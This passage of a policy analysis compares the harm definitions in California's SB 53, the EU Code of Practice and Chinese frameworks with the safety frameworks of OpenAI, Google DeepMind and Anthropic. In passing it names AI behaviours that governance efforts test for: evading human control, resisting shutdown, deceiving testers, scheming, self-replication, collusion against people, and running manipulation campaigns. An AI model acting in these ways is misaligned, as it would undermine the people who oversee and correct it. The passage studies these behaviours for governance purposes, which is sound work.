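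California's rules on incident reports don't fill the gap. A single death can count as a critical safety incident, but only if it results from stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. California must also accept incident reports from the public, so a bereaved parent could submit one, but a death that followed an ordinary conversation wouldn't meet the definition. This exclusion fits poorly with the legislature's finding that incident reporting helps to monitor the effects of AI after its release.

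Discrimination and lost jobs fit the statute even less well. Neither matches any of its pathways, and the wages someone would have earned in a job they never got are probably not property.

### Europe: the developer decides

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to public health, fundamental rights and society, so it is wide enough to include all three harms. But none of them is among the Code's four specified risks, so a developer has to assess them fully only if it decides that they are systemic. The hardest part of that test is whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models.

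Whether dependence counts as a systemic risk under the Code is arguable. The Code gives public mental health as an example of what a developer must consider, but people formed attachments to much simpler chatbots decades ago, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models. A critic could answer that a model that remembers details of a user's life and speaks in a warm, natural voice poses a different risk from a program that repeats the user's sentences as questions. Discrimination is hard to classify for the same reason, because weaker models are biased too.

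Lost jobs pass this part of the test most easily, because only a capable model can replace a junior programmer. It is harder to show that they are the right sort of harm, because the closest wording in recital 110 is "economic security" and a developer could point out that total employment is still growing.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any signatory has classified one of these harms as systemic. Developers report to the AI Office on how they identified their models' risks, but what they publish may be redacted or only a high-level summary, according to *GPAI Code of Practice* by ALLAI, a Dutch organization that took part in consultations on the Code. OpenAI, a signatory, announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, but a company can run such a test without deciding that the risk is systemic.

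Incident reporting doesn't depend on that decision. A signatory has 10 days to report a death after learning that its model led to it, even indirectly. The company might learn this from a credible lawsuit. Europe's rules could therefore require a report on a single suicide, although California's would not require one even for sixty. A slow fall in hiring, which has no identifiable victims, would not lead to such a report.

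### China: all three on the list

TC260 lists algorithmic bias among the inherent risks in Framework 3.0. According to the framework, bias can arise when developers, knowingly or not, build in their own preferences through the factors they select and how they weight them, or when training data is of poor quality or lacks variety. Two other entries cover careless labeling, which can amplify discrimination, and AI-generated training data, which can compound existing biases.

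Framework 3.0 lists emotional dependence under embodied AI, alongside physical boundaries and unclear responsibility for accidents. That entry fits a companion robot better than a chatbot. The 2025 version was broader and covered AI products "built on human-like interaction", as quoted by China Daily.

Framework 2.0 began treating employment as a separate risk. The law professor Wen Yuheng gave it as an example of the derivative risks added in that version. He was speaking in an interview with the state broadcaster, which the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 reprinted.

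| Harm | California | EU Code | China's Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence and self-harm | Not covered | Developer decides, but must report a death | Listed |
| Discrimination | Not covered | Developer decides, but must report a breach of equality law | Listed |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Not covered | Developer decides | Listed in 2.0 |

TC260's method of grading risks also suits harms that add up across many people, because a companion app with 50 million users would score high on scale even if each user faced only a small risk. However, the Framework is not binding. The content standard for public chatbots carries more weight and covers discrimination and harm to mental health, but it tests individual answers, so it can miss dependence that develops even when every answer is harmless.

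### The case for a short list

Maldonado defends narrow definitions by arguing that discrimination and misuse of data belong in laws about how people use AI. The argument is stronger when combined with the fact that slow harms leave time for correction. Families can sue, attorneys general can investigate, and economists can track monthly payroll figures and report to lawmakers. After an engineered virus is released, it is too late to adjust the rules and try again. A company's safety staff and a regulator's attention are both limited, so it makes sense to reserve a special law for disasters that ordinary law would address too late.

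California took a similar position in SB 53's findings, which call for "targeted interventions" and for alerting the public to serious harms from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. A law about biased hiring tools would make little sense if it covered only frontier models, because a small model can do just as much damage in hiring.

Other laws cover some of these harms. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Employers who use a model to help choose staff are still subject to anti-discrimination laws.

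### The case for counting accumulated harm

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes the assumption that slow harms are recoverable. In a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*, she distinguishes decisive risks, in which an advanced AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's institutions and its ability to cope, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse. If she is right, a list of harms limited to single events leaves out one route to irreversible disaster.

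ALLAI, whose president Catelijne Muller was one of the experts in the drafting process, goes further. It lists a model's ability to "scale discrimination" alongside easing the development of CBRN materials and evading human control, and regards every systemic risk as unacceptable. It also objects to letting developers decide how much systemic risk to accept, because they profit from the release. At the least, it wants a company that releases a model despite a systemic risk to show what public benefit justifies the release.

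ALLAI welcomes the final Code for no longer treating risks to fundamental rights as secondary. This praise seems generous, because a developer can still end its assessment of discrimination by deciding that the risk isn't systemic. A complete ban on systemic risk would also be hard to apply to bias, because every large model probably has some. Regulators would have to prohibit all large models or decide how much bias is tolerable, a judgment ALLAI doesn't want companies to make.

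A better reason for a longer list of harms is that the people harmed can't see the pattern, because each knows only about their own case, such as a death in the family or a rejected job application. The developer can search millions of conversations for signs of dependence, or test the same résumé under a thousand different names before release. Lawsuits don't replace these checks, because they come after the injury and depend on someone suspecting the cause.

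This argument is strong for dependence, where the developer has the evidence and can change the product, and nearly as strong for discrimination. It is much weaker for jobs. OpenAI can't see whom an accounting firm decided not to hire, and economists with access to millions of payroll records still disagree about what caused the gap. A developer required to predict the effect on employment before release would mostly be guessing. Economists would get better data if developers had to publish how people use their models at work.

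## How developers write for two lists, and what Chinese developers use

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a document explaining which severe harms the company tests its models for and what it does if a model is too dangerous. None of the three frameworks has a category for discrimination, emotional dependence or lost jobs. All three cover harmful manipulation, although California doesn't require it.

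That makes manipulation the best test of whether a legal definition changes what companies do. Weapons and hacking are poor tests because company policies on them influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that companies wrote voluntary frameworks first, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them.

### One document for California and Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework the Code requires. In it, OpenAI uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks.

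OpenAI took its figures from California's SB 53 but left out serious injuries, which the statute counts along with deaths. OpenAI's definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. A gas attack that put 200 people in intensive care without killing anyone would cross the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may have no legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figures only as an example of severe harm, but an employee who relied on OpenAI's document could easily overlook injuries.

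The categories of harm come from the Code. OpenAI's entries on CBRN and cyber offense repeat much of the Code's wording, so they cover help for human hackers, which California leaves out. Its entry on loss of control starts with the Code's phrase about people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, then adds California's pathways for evading control and for autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft.

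Combining autonomous theft with loss of control is a little awkward. Suppose a thief tells an agent to empty a company's accounts and leaves it to work unsupervised. Under SB 53 this might be an autonomous theft, but nobody has lost control of the agent, because it is doing what its user wanted.

OpenAI's tiers for cyber offense also cover a danger that California's single-incident rule doesn't cover. The middle tier includes models that can increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. A model that made $50 million attacks far more common could reach that tier without causing a billion-dollar incident.

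The list of harms is the same in both places, but some duties apply only in Europe. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if its reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, while an American company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with SB 53.

### Three approaches to manipulation

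OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, and its examples include election interference and influence operations. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but not of this one, and it has set no manipulation tiers. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

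This makes some sense, because an influence operation can consist of thousands of posts that look harmless individually, and a company can see the pattern only once people are using its model. But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI's framework doesn't seem to meet that requirement, unless the full version contains more than the public summary.

Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, two months after the Code's final text, and kept it in the revised version of April 2026. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale". The company still labels the threshold exploratory.

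When Google introduced the threshold, a representative said the company had developed new tests that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later linked the threshold to the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues.

The severe-harm condition makes this a high threshold. The models that beat expert debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues caused no obvious damage, so Google could reasonably place a model with the same abilities below its threshold.

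Anthropic has manipulation tiers and an accompanying test, which first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The model gets simulated social media accounts and has to run a whole campaign, such as one that discourages people from voting, while moderators and opponents obstruct it. Testers use a version of the model with reduced safety training because they want to measure its capabilities rather than its refusals.

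In July 2026 Anthropic reported that such a version of Claude Opus 5 was still well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second manipulation tier. The company cautioned that the setting is simulated and that the test appears saturated, meaning that strong models score too high to be told apart. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model could sway a real election.

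### Anthropic's separate lists

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It sets out its own views separately in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" differently in the two documents. In the voluntary policy, it gives the phrase its plain meaning, with threats to human existence as an example, and leaves SB 53's thresholds to its compliance documents. An attack that killed sixty people could therefore be catastrophic under California's definition but fall far short of the harms the voluntary policy addresses. For new chemical and biological weapons, the policy's benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

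The lists of harms also differ. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for manipulation or cyberattacks, which the compliance framework covers. Anthropic (2026) applies the same chemical and biological thresholds under both documents.

Anthropic may have added harmful manipulation to its compliance framework after announcing it. The announcement's summary mentioned cyber offense, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. By July 23, 2026, Anthropic was also listing harmful manipulation. The Commission's enforcement powers began ten days later, so the EU rules are the most likely reason for the change, though the first summary may have been incomplete.

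Anthropic's proposal for an American federal law also leaves out manipulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four categories as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic may have left out manipulation to avoid a fight over the First Amendment, or because it doesn't rank manipulation among the worst dangers.

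OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework also seems to have a shorter list. In *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, Marchetti (2026) reports criticism that the company had earlier dropped manipulation from it. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Document | Harms covered | Deaths or dollars | Does it differ by jurisdiction? |
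|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, as an example | Same harms, some extra duties in the EU |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | No figure | No |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyber offense, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation | SB 53's thresholds belong here, according to the voluntary policy | One document for SB 53 and other legal requirements |
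| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | COVID-19 as a yardstick for new weapons | Voluntary, so not tied to any one law |

Companies cover automated AI research prominently in their voluntary documents, which goes further than lawmakers required, as neither law gives it its own category.

### How severe is "severe"?

Google DeepMind doesn't define severe harm with a number. In April 2026 it added a lower level for harm that is "significant but not severe", which applies to CBRN and misalignment but not to cyberattacks or manipulation. It doesn't say where one level ends and the other begins. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

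Google's thresholds for weapons and hacking don't include a number, which has one advantage. They refer to "additional expected harm" and don't require a single incident, so forty moderate cyberattacks could count together if the total harm was severe.

Google also considers what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk. SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't allow this argument. The reasoning is sound for one release, but if every company used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

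Anthropic has the same worry about weak competitors and has responded by promising less. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to meet the recommendations for the industry.

### A Chinese framework with an international list

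In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their own Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is a voluntary proposal for developers and separate from TC260's Framework. The laboratory has used it to test models in seven areas:

- cyber offense
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
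- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion, in which AI systems work together against people's interests

This list is close to the European one. The first three areas match named risks in the Code, apart from nuclear and radiological weapons, and most of the others appear in the Code's entry on loss of control. None of the seven areas covers ideology, social order, employment or the supply of chips, all of which TC260 lists. The two Chinese lists moved closer on one point in 2026, when TC260 added models that deceive their testers to the flaws it identifies in existing technology.

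For each area, the framework sets a red line, which a developer must not cross, and a yellow line, which serves as an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model is beyond the red line, its developer should suspend development or release.

Under the laboratory's method, assessors decide where a model belongs by considering the setting in which people use it, who or what might cause harm, and the capability that would make the harm possible. TC260's grading method does not consider who or what might cause harm, so it deals less well with a lone terrorist, whose use of a chatbot would score low for scale.

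In the laboratory's 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. So a Chinese institute was applying a warning line for manipulation almost a year before OpenAI published a framework that had no such line.

### What Chinese companies publish

Chinese companies have published little of this kind. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers with the Code. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a safety framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies twelve companies with frontier safety policies, none of them from mainland China.

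The companies may still test for dangerous capabilities without publishing a policy, and some may have published one since. The content standard with 31 risks has clearer practical consequences for them than the laboratory's list or TC260's Framework, because a public chatbot has to go through the filing process that the standard supports. A Chinese company can therefore know exactly how many test questions it needs on social stability, even if it has no published threshold for help with a biological weapon.

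### Does the widest list become the standard?

TC260's list is the widest of the three, and none of the American developers has adopted it. They also haven't made separate categories out of the examples on the Code's longer list, such as discrimination and public mental health. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do apply the Code's short list, and they don't limit any of its categories to Europe. Their documents therefore cover manipulation for readers in California too, although the state's law doesn't require them to mention it.

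California can fine a developer that departs from its own SB 53 framework, so OpenAI may have made its promises about manipulation enforceable by including them in that framework. OpenAI would probably reply that the statute requires a framework only for catastrophic risks and that everything else in the document is voluntary. The dispute is unlikely to arise under the present text, because OpenAI promises so little about manipulation. But the risk of a fine gives any company a reason to keep such promises vague or to put more ambitious ones in a separate voluntary policy.

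The companies' voluntary documents and legislative proposals suggest that not all of them would have chosen Europe's list. The Code has probably changed what they write and, at Anthropic, what they test. There is much less evidence that it has changed which models they release. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners because of concerns about biology and hacking, but no developer seems to have held back or restricted a model because of its manipulation score.
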